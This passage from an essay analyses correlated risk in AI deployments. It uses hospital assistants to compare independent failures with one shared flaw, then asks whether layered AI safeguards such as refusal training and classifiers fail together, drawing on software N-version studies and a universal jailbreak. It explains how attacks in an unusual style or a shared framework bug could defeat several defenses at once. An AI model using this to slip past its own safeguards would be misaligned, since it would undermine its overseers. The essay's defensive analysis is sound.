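Two systems can cause the same average harm but spread it differently. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance per year of a leak that costs £1 million. The expected total is 10 leaks a year, costing £10 million. If the leaks are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 0.2%.

Now suppose all 1,000 assistants share one possible flaw, which has a 1% chance per year of making them all leak. The expected annual cost is still £10 million, but a year in which they leak would cost £1 billion.

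| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Chance of a year with no leaks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 leak in the same year | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |
| Cost if all 1,000 leak | £1 billion | £1 billion |

An insurer that can pay £20 million a year could cover the independent failures in nearly every year, but the shared flaw would bankrupt it. The cost per hospital may also rise when they all fail together. Ten hospitals that lose access to their records can send patients to their neighbours, but 1,000 hospitals may have nowhere to send them.

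A shared flaw also makes a clean record misleading. If failures were independent, the hospitals would have several leaks in almost any year and would soon know roughly how safe their assistants were. With the shared flaw, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no leaks for 50 years. Somebody who compared the two systems after ten years would probably conclude that the one with the shared flaw was perfect, even though it is more dangerous.

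Critics can argue that AI is especially exposed to a single flaw, because thousands of organisations use the same few models and a universal jailbreak may work on all of them. Supporters can answer that ordinary computing is just as concentrated, as Spectre and the overflow in Lean's runtime showed. The company that runs a shared model can also stop or change it everywhere within hours, which nobody can do with a billion processors.

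Both sides have a point, but Hansson's objection applies here too, because the shared risk from a model adds to the shared risk from processors. A fair comparison would have to include the chance of a very bad year as well as the average.

### Whether layers of AI safeguards fail together

AI developers try to reduce the risk with several layers of defense, such as refusal training, a classifier for requests and another for answers. As with the reactor's two shutdown systems, the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 1% of attacks might together let through one in a million, or 1% if they all miss the same ones.

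Engineers have tested the same idea in ordinary software by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance that the system fails could be from zero to about 1%.

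Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions do improve reliability, though by much less than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Different programmers can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for all of them to handle correctly.

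Hard inputs are likely to be a bigger problem for AI safeguards, because attackers look for them. Suppose 2% of attacks use an unusual style that each of two layers misses half the time, and both layers stop everything else. Each layer then misses 1% of attacks overall. The share that gets past both is 2% × 50% × 50%, or one in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 you would get by multiplying the two overall rates. An attacker who uses only the unusual style gets past both layers a quarter of the time.

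The universal jailbreak from Anthropic's public challenge is some direct evidence that layers of AI defenses share weaknesses, because it had to get past the classifiers and also get the model to answer. But one success doesn't show how often the layers fail together, and adding classifiers clearly helped in Anthropic's fixed test.

Supporters can reasonably reply that AI developers can measure the overlap by sending the same attacks to each layer separately and counting how many get past both. In the example above, independent layers would both miss about one attack in 10,000, while the layers with a shared weakness would both miss about 50 in 10,000. Such a test can reveal a shared weakness to the attacks it includes, but, as Butler and Finelli explain for software, it can't establish that failures are independent at rates too low to observe.

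Layers that work in different ways should be less likely to fail together. An unusual writing style may fool two language models, but it won't give the assistant a permission it lacks. The layers may still depend on the same software. According to Markovic, half of the more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026 were in the frameworks that coordinate AI agents. If the hospital's classifier and one-file limit both run inside such a framework, a single bug there could disable both.

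The hospital could instead enforce the one-file limit in its records system, on a separate computer. An attacker who fooled the assistant and its classifier would still have to break into the records system. But if one administrator password controls both computers, anyone who steals it can turn off both protections.
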